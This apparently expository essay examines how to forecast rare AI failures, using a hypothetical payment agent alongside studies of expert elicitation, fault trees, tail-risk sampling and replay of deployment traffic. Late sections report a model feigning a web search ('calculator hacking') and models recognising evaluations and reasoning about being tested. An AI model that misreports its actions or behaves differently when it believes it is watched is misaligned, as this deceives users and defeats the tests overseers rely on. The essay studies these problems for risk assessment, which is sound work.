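Forecasters underestimated how well the models would do on a written test and overestimated how much they would help a beginner at a laboratory bench. "AI capability in biology" is therefore too broad a description of a seed question, because someone who always expected AI to do well would have passed on the first question and failed on the second. The bench trial is closer to the danger than the written test, though it still covers only one step towards an epidemic.

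The virologists, who knew the most about the work, did worst, perhaps because experienced scientists forget how hard it is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy, so this result doesn't justify leaving virologists off a panel.

Accuracy on the trial also made little difference to the estimate of the outbreak. The 15 people who best predicted the trial, on 12 questions with known answers, gave a median estimate of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. That difference is small relative to the panel's disagreement, since the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. All 12 questions came from the same study, so they provide less information than 12 independent seed questions would.

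The panel thought the trial was relevant. Its members raised their median estimate of the outbreak's probability from 0.3% to 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the language-model group succeeded and only 5% of the other group did. The size of that change is a useful measure of how relevant a result is to a danger, but the data can't show whether people who are better at predicting the result are also better at predicting the danger.

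### How rarity multiplies the questions

Even a perfectly relevant seed runs into an arithmetical problem if it asks whether a rare event will happen. Suppose one expert gives each of a long list of unrelated failures a chance of 1 in 1,000, another gives each of them 1 in 10,000, and the first is right. Every failure that occurs is ten times as likely on the first expert's forecast, so it multiplies the evidence for that expert by ten. Every failure that doesn't occur shifts the evidence very slightly towards the second expert. On a logarithmic scale, the average gain per question is

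0.001 × ln(10) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0014

To favour the first expert by 20 to 1, the evidence has to reach ln(20), or about 3. At an average of 0.0014 per question, that takes about 2,100 questions. Each expert would need 70 hours to answer them at two minutes a question. About two of the 2,100 possible failures would occur. There is a 12% chance that none would, and the evidence would then favour the wrong expert by about seven to one.

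| True rate | Rival forecast | Independent questions needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 21 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 210 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 2.1 million |

If the expert who said 1 in 10,000 is right, reaching 20 to 1 in that expert's favor takes even more questions, about 4,500.

Asking for rates avoids much of this, because one question can then draw on millions of trials. The payment company has records of ten million transactions. If the agent makes a duplicate payment once per million transactions, the records will contain about ten cases, and the count would rarely be below 4 or above 17 by chance. An expert who said one in ten million would have predicted only one. One such question therefore distinguishes two forecasts that would otherwise take millions of yes-or-no questions to tell apart.

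The company could use those records to write a set of seed questions, such as how often the agent paid in the wrong currency, sent money before the approval arrived or used an out-of-date account number. The answers fall in the right range of probability, and estimating them requires the right knowledge. The company's own engineers may have already seen the answers, so they would need questions from another firm's records. To also test whether experts can predict how failure rates change, the organisers could withhold the first month of results from the next version of the agent.

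The records contain only failures that have already occurred, so success on these seeds would show that an expert understands known weaknesses and can handle small numbers. It would be much weaker evidence that the expert can estimate the chance of a new kind of failure, such as two agents agreeing on a transfer that neither customer wanted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the same point about long-range AI forecasts, where how to weight forecasters by their short-run accuracy remains an open problem.

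### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. It is intended for use without knowing the actual outcome. In the version that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose, organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the median of the other's forecasts. The scores are ready within days, even if the question is about 2100.

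The idea is that if you expect the other team to work hard and you can't talk to them, your best prediction of their answer is your own best estimate of the truth. But teams could do just as well by secretly agreeing on a number, or by all picking an obvious one, such as 1%, without doing any work. The organisers need rules that make both impractical.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions with checkable answers. Participants rewarded for predicting other forecasters' answers were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting events, and both groups did better than a control group. But the first group predicted the answers of a separate group of superforecasters, not each other's, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out. The experiment therefore shows that people will research a question properly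 to guess what well-informed forecasters think, but not what happens when nobody is well informed.

For questions beyond 2030, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predict others' forecasts. These scores did turn out to be related to participants' estimates of risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares estimates of the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100. Among superforecasters, the best-scoring fifth gave 0.4% and the worst-scoring fifth gave 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

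One reading is that people who understand both sides of the argument end up less worried. But people also tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 32% and expects the rest of the group to be nearly as worried will predict the group's answers badly, while someone near the middle can predict them well by repeating their own opinion. Neither score depends on who is right about extinction. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters did better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small circle who often discuss forecasts together, and that they were no better at predicting the experts. The superforecasters had also given lower probabilities than the experts to all four of the AI results that came true.

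The method has a worse problem with rare failures, because the most valuable expert may be the one who knows something the others don't. In the five-expert example, the median was 1 in 10,000, but the expert who said 1 in 10 might have read the code of the next update. If the other team hasn't read it, the answer that scores best is 1 in 10,000, and the warning is lost. The payment company should do what the tournament did and ask people for both their own forecast and their prediction of everyone else's. If someone writes "1 in 10, but the others will say 1 in 10,000", the organisers should find out why before averaging any forecasts.

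## Estimating an AI failure step by step

Decomposition means splitting a failure into steps, estimating each step and combining the answers. It can help because experts who can only guess how often the payment agent will lose money may know fairly precisely how often a fraud filter misses a forged invoice. The organisers can also check that estimate against a count of actual failures, as with reactor parts. But a mistake in combining the estimates can change the total a hundredfold.

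### Trees and networks

An event tree works forward from a trigger. Suppose 1,000 doctored invoices, each with a fraudster's account number in place of the supplier's, reach the agent during 2027. At each later step, either something stops the payment or the payment goes on to the next step.

| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Doctored invoice reaches the agent | | 1,000 |
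| Agent accepts it and prepares the payment | 2% | 20 |
| Fraud filter lets the payment through | 5% | 1 |
| Bank fails to recover the money | 50% | 0.5 |

The tree gives an average of 0.5 unrecovered payments a year, so the chance of at least one in a year is about 39% if the invoices are independent. Each percentage applies only to cases that got past the previous step. The filter might miss 1% of doctored invoices in general, but those that have fooled the agent are probably better forgeries, so the tree should use the filter's miss rate for those invoices.

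An analyst draws a fault tree by starting from the failure and working back to its causes, which join at gates. An AND gate requires all the causes below it to occur, while an OR gate requires only one. The failure at the top of the payment agent's tree is at least one unauthorised, unrecovered payment in 2027. An OR gate below it joins three routes: doctored invoices at 39%, a faulty update at 1%, and two companies' agents agreeing on a transfer that neither customer approved, at perhaps 0.5%. If the routes are independent, the total is 1 − (0.61 × 0.99 × 0.995), or about 40%.

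Doctored invoices account for nearly all of that 40%, but a faulty update is the bigger threat to the company's reserves. If an update misdirects a thousand payments and the bank recovers half, 500 remain unrecovered. At a 1% chance per year, that averages five unrecovered payments a year, ten times as many as the invoices cause.

Trees become awkward when one cause affects several steps, and a Bayesian network handles this better. It is a diagram with arrows to each event from whatever influences it, and it gives the event's probability for every combination of those influences. The analyst could add the quality of the forgery, with arrows to both the agent's check and the filter's. The analyst can also use the network to reason from effects back to causes. If an audit finds that the agent accepted a forged invoice, the forgery was probably a good one, so the filter is more likely to miss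 it too.

### SaferAI's method

The research group SaferAI has turned these tools into a procedure for AI, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks this gave 560 combinations, and SaferAI eventually modelled nine scenarios.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success is split further, into stages that the attacker must complete.
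3. Estimate all of these without AI, from past data and expert review.
4. Choose measurements of AI models that bear on each quantity. So far these have been benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model able to solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the range an expert gave, calculates the yearly damage, and repeats this many times to build up a distribution.

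Murray and colleagues also checked step 3 by falsifying three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending the set to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. The check used only one reviewer, and slightly wrong estimates would have been harder to spot, but other organisers could easily repeat it.

### Two studies with cybersecurity experts

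SaferAI first tried step 5 on a single probability, in a pilot described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked participants how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy malware successfully against a large company. They told the participants that professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. For each of five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, the participants then estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest task in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours.

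Of 20 invited experts, 11 accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left after an hour. The remaining seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misreading what was asked. The results for the harder tasks therefore rest on five people.

| AI available to the criminals | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None (given to the experts) | 25% |
| Models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 | 30–35% |
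| A model that saturates Cybench | 40–65% |

The last range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups, which drew opposite conclusions from the same tasks. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would help them a great deal. The other thought that success at tidy, isolated puzzles is weak evidence that a model can help with real malware development, which is messy.

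Discussion brought estimates within a group closer together. On the fourth task, three members of the more worried group first estimated 55%, 40% and 60%, then 60%, 55% and 60% after talking. With a single panel, the organisers would have seen that agreement without knowing that other experts, discussing the same material separately, were settling on a much lower number. The organisers had divided people by employer, not by opinion, so a single panel's view might have been largely a matter of luck.

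The design may also have pushed the estimates upwards, because the tasks came in order of difficulty and some participants said they felt inclined to raise their answer each time. Participants had fifteen minutes per task, including discussion. They asked what defences the company had and how long the criminals had to succeed, which the question should have specified.

The later study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), was much more ambitious. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and the nine who took part made estimates for one complete scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. Language models stood in for the experts on the other eight scenarios. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, or 50 estimates in all. The study used the IDEA protocol, which requires four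 numbers per estimate, so each expert had to give about 200 numbers, plus written reasons, in each of two rounds. Murray and colleagues say the process takes weeks or months.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers could be almost any size.

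Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they arguably should if everyone has the same information. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38, so some experts allowed for the possibility that their colleagues were right and others hardly did. Two experts gave answers that looked like slips. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it, and the other gave the same answer at all five levels of capability. The second expert may have thought the benchmark was irrelevant, but fatigue seems at least as likely after so many questions.

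The experts expected yearly damage to rise and become harder to predict as AI improved. The average damage was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results because a small share of very bad outcomes pulled it up. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Do narrow questions give better totals?

This method assumes that people estimate a total better by estimating its parts. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off. Narrow questions are easier to think about and can be matched to a particular test or record, but broad questions let experts use what they know about how things usually turn out, including by routes that no analyst has mapped. Experts who answer narrow questions may also imagine different routes at different steps, in which case their combined answer describes an attack that could not happen.

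Suppose an expert's direct estimate of a rare failure is typically wrong by a factor of ten. If the expert instead estimates five steps and multiplies them, and the errors are independent, each step's estimate must typically be within a factor of 2.8 for the product to be as accurate as the direct estimate. If the errors are all in the same direction, each must be within a factor of 1.6. That accuracy seems achievable for a fraud filter with good records, but much less plausible for a step such as "two agents agree on a transfer that neither customer wanted".

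There is little direct evidence on step-by-step estimates. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people in Spain about three events in the following 30 days, such as whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election. Participants first gave a direct probability, then estimated how likely May was to win and how likely a win would have to be for her to take the risk. The researchers combined the two answers using four rules. Three of the rules did better than the direct forecasts, but the fourth, which assumed that May would certainly call an election if her chances were good enough, did worse.

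This is weaker support for decomposition than it looks. Combining the answers helped the poor forecasters and hurt the best ones, which is what happens when a rule pulls everybody's forecasts towards 50%. One of the three successful rules can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, so it would be useless for estimating a rare failure. About half of the combined forecasts still scored worse than a flat answer of 50%. The experiment does show that the choice of formula matters a lot, since the same pairs of answers gave better forecasts than the direct question under some formulas and worse ones under others.

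Jakub Kryś, who works on the method at SaferAI, debated this publicly with a critic named Fabien. Fabien suspected that organisers would do better to describe the AI model in detail to cybersecurity experts and ask them how much damage it would cause. Multiplying estimates of attackers, attempts, success and damage leaves out how these factors affect each other. If an attack becomes very profitable, far more people will attempt it, and if losses grow, victims will spend more on defence. An expert who answers the direct question can take both effects into account.

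Kryś replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. He cited three studies from 1988 to 1996 in favour of splitting. He granted that they might not apply to this kind of model and that the gain might disappear when the parts are recombined. He also wanted to know where the risk comes from, which a single total can't show, and he worried that experts asked for a total will each picture a different scenario without realising it.

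Fabien thought agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. He argued that if experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and a model chosen by the organisers hides this. Kryś answered that narrow questions at least separate real disagreement from misunderstanding. He accepted that the biggest drawback of his models was probably that they didn't respond to events. He said SaferAI would like to use both approaches and compare them but had lacked the time and money.

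Fabien's argument is stronger for estimating the total. SaferAI's own pilot asked about a single step, and participants still had to ask which defences to assume. The payment agent's tree also leaves out feedback. It has no link between the 1,000 doctored invoices and the agent's 2% error rate, but if the error rate doubled and criminals responded by sending five times as many invoices, losses would rise tenfold. However, a total doesn't help a company decide whether to spend money on the filter or the bank's recovery service. The company should ask for both a step-by-step estimate and a direct estimate of the total, from different experts so that neither answer anchors the other. If the tree gives 0.1% and the direct estimate is 2%, the company should ask the experts who gave the direct estimate what they considered that the tree leaves out.

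### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a bad payment has to get past five safeguards, each of which misses 10% of bad payments. If the misses are independent, one bad payment in 100,000 gets past all five.

Now suppose that 20% of bad payments look completely ordinary, with a familiar supplier and the usual amount. Each safeguard misses 40% of these and only 2.5% of the rest. The average is unchanged, because 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% is 10%. But the chance that all five fail is now

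0.2 × 0.4⁵ + 0.8 × 0.025⁵ ≈ 0.00205

or about 1 in 490, which is 205 times higher. Nearly all the payments that get past the first two safeguards are ordinary-looking ones, and the later safeguards are bad at catching those.

| Safeguard | Average chance of a miss | Chance of a miss if all earlier safeguards missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 39.4% |
| 4 | 10% | 40.0% |
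| 5 | 10% | 40.0% |
| All five | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 490 |

Each of the five experts is correct that their safeguard misses 10% of bad payments. The organisers introduce the whole error when they multiply the five estimates.

The same hidden factor has a smaller effect at an OR gate, where it lowers the probability of failure instead of raising it. If any one of five routes can cause a failure and each has a 10% chance, the total probability is 41% if the routes are independent and 28% with the hidden factor. So analysts should worry most about dependence when a low estimate assumes that several safeguards fail independently, as with the backup generators at Fukushima.

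Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, and that modellers can rarely justify this assumption. An AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at the others. SaferAI's method partly addresses this by fixing the AI's capability in each calculation and having experts answer for that level. It also asks for the chance of success at each stage given success at the one before, which is the right question if experts picture an attacker who has already come that far. If they picture an average attacker, their answers will resemble the middle column of the table.

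Ten quantities have 45 pairs, so looking for one or two shared causes is more practical than modelling every dependence. For the payment agent, the organisers could ask what would make several safeguards fail together, then ask for each safeguard's miss rate with and without that cause. This roughly doubles the number of questions, which is a modest amount of extra work to avoid a 205-fold error.

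Disagreement between experts can also act as a hidden factor. Suppose one expert thinks each of five safeguards misses 40% of cases, and another thinks each misses 2.5%. Averaging their answers for each safeguard and then multiplying gives 1 in 2,300. Calculating each expert's total and then averaging gives 1 in 195. SaferAI's simulation avoids the mistake of averaging first by using one expert's answers at a time.

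### Bands and lower bounds

With errors this large, estimating an exact percentage for every step may be wasted effort. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, instead recommend bands that each cover about a factor of ten. They also aim for "a mediocre answer to the right question", preferring to cover many dangers roughly rather than a few precisely.

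Part of their reasoning is that an engineer can diagram a power grid's generators, lines and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but a neural network has no comparable parts. So although the payment agent's tree can have separate entries for the filter, the spending limit and the bank, "the agent accepts a doctored invoice" has to remain a single step that someone tests or estimates as a whole.

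Estimating each step as a band instead of a single number shows how much uncertainty accumulates. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. If an assessor puts each in the band from 1% to 10%, the product is between one in a million and one in 1,000. An assessor who chose 3% for each would get one in 37,000, which looks far more certain than it is.

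Even a careful tree can leave out some of the ways that harm could happen. For this reason, experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested that many scenario models may in effect give lower bounds on risk. Such models can help a company compare safeguards, but they are a poor basis for declaring a system safe. The experts were also sceptical of adding detail where data are thin, because it can make a result look more accurate while making it more sensitive to guesses.

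The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the branches in the tree aren't too high, and estimates of vividly described failures often are. For example, ten vividly described branches at 1% each could add up to more than the true risk, even if the tree left out the branch that eventually causes the failure.

### A test that someone could run on the road

Settling the argument over narrow and direct questions requires a system that experts can estimate in both ways and that soon produces enough failures to count. Automated vehicles are a good candidate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares driverless cars with ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, using the miles and crashes that companies report to California. An earlier study that it discusses estimated that human ride-hailing drivers had one crash per 15,414 miles. At a similar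 rate, driverless cars would have about 65 crashes in a million miles, enough to show whether a forecast was wrong by a factor of two.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) calculates a vehicle's accident probability step by step from failures of its own systems and hazards on the road, and estimates some of the inputs from data. But no published study appears to have asked a panel of experts to estimate these numbers in advance and then compared their answers with crash reports.

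Such a study could randomly assign half the experts to forecast next year's crash rate directly and the other half to estimate it step by step. It would have to record software changes during the year, because *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that an update can break the assumption of a constant failure rate. The payment agent has the same problem, so the study would be a fair rehearsal for estimating its failures. Crashes are much more common than the failures that worry the payment company most, so the result would leave some doubt about which method works better for one-in-a-million events. It would still be far better evidence than three forecasts about an election, a soft drink and a tennis player.

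## Failures that no test has shown and no one has listed

Driverless cars crash often enough to compare a forecast with the actual number of crashes, but the payment company may have no failures to compare a forecast with. Suppose its engineers have imagined an unauthorised transfer that the bank can't reverse, and the agent has handled all 100,000 of their realistic test transactions correctly. The company wants to know how much that result should lower the experts' estimates.

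### What 100,000 clean tests rule out

If each transaction independently has a chance p of failing, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. A failure rate is hard to believe if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest believable rate is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the earlier figure of 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt comes from it. With 100,000 tests and no failures, the upper bound is 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion transactions would include 30,000 failures, and the agent's ten million transactions a year would include 300. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests haven't shown that.

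The bound also depends on the tests being independent. If the engineers wrote 1,000 invoices and ran each one 100 times with different dates, they have only about 1,000 independent tests for any failure triggered by an invoice's wording, and the bound for those failures rises to 3 in 1,000.

Experts may have good reasons to believe that the rate is well below the bound. A convenient way to combine such a belief with the test results is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose mean is a/(a + b). Each clean test adds 1 to b and leaves a unchanged. An expert who expects one failure in 10,000 transactions might start with Beta(1, 9,999). After 100,000 clean tests, the mean falls to 1 in 110,000. A more optimistic expert might start with Beta(1, 999,999), which has a mean of 1 in a million. The same tests would lower that mean to 1 in 1.1 million.

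The tests cut the first expert's estimate elevenfold and hardly changed the second's, which narrowed the gap between them from a hundredfold to tenfold. Bringing them within a factor of two would take nearly a million clean tests. Evidence about the payment agent is so sparse that the experts' starting beliefs matter disproportionately, as Beard and colleagues note they do for existential risks. In most scientific work, evidence soon outweighs what people believed at the start.

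In this formula, b has the same effect as clean tests. The optimistic expert is as confident as someone who began with no idea of the rate and then saw about a million transactions go well. Organisers can ask the expert whether their knowledge of this agent is as strong as the evidence from a million clean transactions.

Three experts could all give a mean estimate of 1 in 10,000 and still draw very different conclusions from the same tests, because the probability distributions behind their estimates can have different shapes.

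| Belief before the tests | What the expert thinks | Mean after 100,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 99,990) | The rate is close to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Beta(1, 9,999) | The rate could be several times higher, or close to zero | 1 in 110,000 |
| Beta(0.1, 999.9) | There is probably almost no risk, but there may be a serious fault | 1 in 1 million |

The expert in the last row learns the most, because 100,000 tests would very probably have exposed a serious fault. A panel that collects only best guesses can't tell these three people apart.

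### Two arguments from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when aircraft began to depend on software that had to fail less than about once in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if a program has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about 50%.

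The payment agent's version starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After n clean transactions, the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With 100,000 clean tests, that is about 50% for the next 100,000 transactions and about 1% for a full year of ten million. Anyone more confident than this must be relying on something other than the tests. Littlewood and Strigini considered the usual kinds of other evidence, such as a careful development process and experience with similar programs, and concluded that none could justify the extreme confidence that aircraft software required.

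The same year, Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined possible ways around the testing problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testing many copies at once helps, but ten thousand copies would still need more than eleven years to accumulate a billion hours. Separate teams could also write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. That would work very well if the versions failed independently, but showing that they do would take about as much testing as measuring the tiny failure rate directly.

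The payment company is in a somewhat better position, because a test transaction takes seconds. To bound the failure rate at one in a billion, it would need to run three billion tests without a failure. At a cent each, the tests would cost $30 million, which a large company might pay. The company would also need three billion invoices as varied as real ones, and it would have to start again whenever it replaced the model.

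### Getting more out of each test

Both arguments assume that a test either passes or fails. But a language model's output varies from run to run, so an invoice that the agent handles correctly today might go wrong in one run out of a million. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a single run can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

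The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues relies on these hidden probabilities. They convert each test query's probability p of drawing out the bad behaviour to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such a score is, fit a straight line, and extend it. Because the line is straight, the forecast value of −ln p for the worst query falls by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

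Suppose the riskiest 1% of test invoices each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing a wrong payment, and the riskiest 0.1% each have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. If p is this minimum chance, moving from the riskiest 1% to the riskiest 0.1% divides −ln p by 1.5. The line extrapolates by dividing −ln p by 1.5 again for each further tenfold cut in the share of invoices.

| How rare the invoice is | Chance that it causes a wrong payment |
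|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 15 (forecast) |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6 (forecast) |

A thousand test invoices, run once each, would almost certainly all have passed, but the worst invoice in a year of ten million is forecast to go wrong about one time in six.

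Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. These results are respectable for a hundredfold extrapolation, but the smaller and larger sets of queries came from the same generator, so the tests did not include any change in users.

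The errors look worse on real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats and forecast how likely the worst of them was to make a model open its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. It was about 60 times too low in one example, which they chose because the error was large.

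Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a small test set can lack a whole kind of input. If one invoice in 100,000 contains a forged change of bank details, a set of 1,000 invoices has a 99% chance of containing none. The line then describes only ordinary invoices, while ten million real ones include about a hundred forgeries. A better forecasting method can't fix this if the agent's behaviour on ordinary invoices carries no information about how it handles forgeries. They therefore suggest training the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. However, the developer presumably still needs some examples of the rare kind of input to train on.

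The hidden probabilities are themselves hard to measure. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of expressing the same thing. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, then scale each bad answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If half of the altered copy's answers are bad, and those answers are on average 5,000 times less likely from the original, the original's rate is 1 in 10,000. They could estimate probabilities of about that size with 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a payment company that rents its model won't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports estimates for twelve models, including two frontier ones,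 but for a different failure, the runaway use of computing resources.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave one with a probability of about one in a million when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% of the time when asked how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread". That was the worst of 25 rewordings, so it isn't typical, but a company with millions of customers will receive many rewordings. Even a precise probability of failure on one invoice is a poor guide to the probability of failure on the next supplier's version.

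This field is young, and its results need checking. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes that researchers commit in advance to testing how well a curve fits and whether the result holds under a different cut-off for what counts as extreme. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability", so red-team exercises don't replace this work.

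### Replaying real traffic

A company that already has customers can test a new model on real conversations instead of writing artificial tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes conversations with an older model, removes identifying details, deletes the last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. Another model then grades the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind serves as a forecast of its rate after release.

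Across three releases, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute this mainly to fixable differences between their simulation and the live product.

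For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. But they were closer for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half. These large changes matter most to a company deciding whether to release an update.

Replay alone is not enough to test an agent that acts on the world. For example, a company shouldn't let an untested agent send real payments, so it has to simulate the bank as well. OpenAI tried something similar with a coding agent, using a language model to imitate the results of the agent's commands. When this simulator had access to the original conversation, the code and records of past commands, another model could no longer tell its output from real results.

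Replaying conversations is still likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing among a million replayed ones. The researchers also searched some 700,000 conversations after GPT-5.4's release for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They calculated that the search would reliably detect a new kind only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations, and even this assumes that the search never misses anything that appears ten times. At that rate, a new failure in the payment agent would happen nearly 300 times a year.

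### Tests that the agent recognises

The rule of three assumes that the agent behaves in a test as it does at work, which may not be true of a model that can tell the difference. When Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of ordinary evaluations and 5.4% of the real conversations. Tests were often recognisable from their format, such as an exam-style question.

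Recognising a test when asked, thinking about it unprompted and acting on it are different things. But in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of cases in real use.

Suppose the payment agent recognises 99% of its 100,000 tests and is more careful in those. In the worst case, the recognised tests provide no evidence about how it behaves in real use. Only the other 1,000 count, so the upper bound rises from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 failures in a year. Adding more tests of the same kind would lower that bound slowly, because the agent would recognise 99% of those too. Replaying real traffic works better. In OpenAI's experiment, the model showed signs of treating a replayed conversation as a test at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

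### Branches that nobody drew

The discussion so far applies to failures that someone knows to look for. When nobody knows what to look for, a panel's estimate depends on whether its members allow for causes missing from their list, which people are bad at doing.

The best-known evidence comes from *Fault Trees*, a 1978 paper by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein. They showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases and divided them among the branches. On average, they assigned 7.8% of the cases to "all other problems".

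Another group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The first group had given those three a total of 39%, so "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. Participants moved about a sixth of the missing probability to "all other problems" and spread the rest over the branches they could still see. Garage mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" still rose only about half as much as it should have.

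Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons. People may fail to think of causes that aren't listed. They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and so file an ignition fault under "battery". Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The last reason should worry the payment company, because experts on a panel have good reason to assume that the organisers were thorough.

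The experiment doesn't quite show that panels underestimate the total risk. The car had already failed to start in all 100 cases, so omitting a cause could only inflate the estimates for the others. In a tree like the payment agent's, the same omission would lower the estimated total, but both errors come from overlooking causes that aren't listed.

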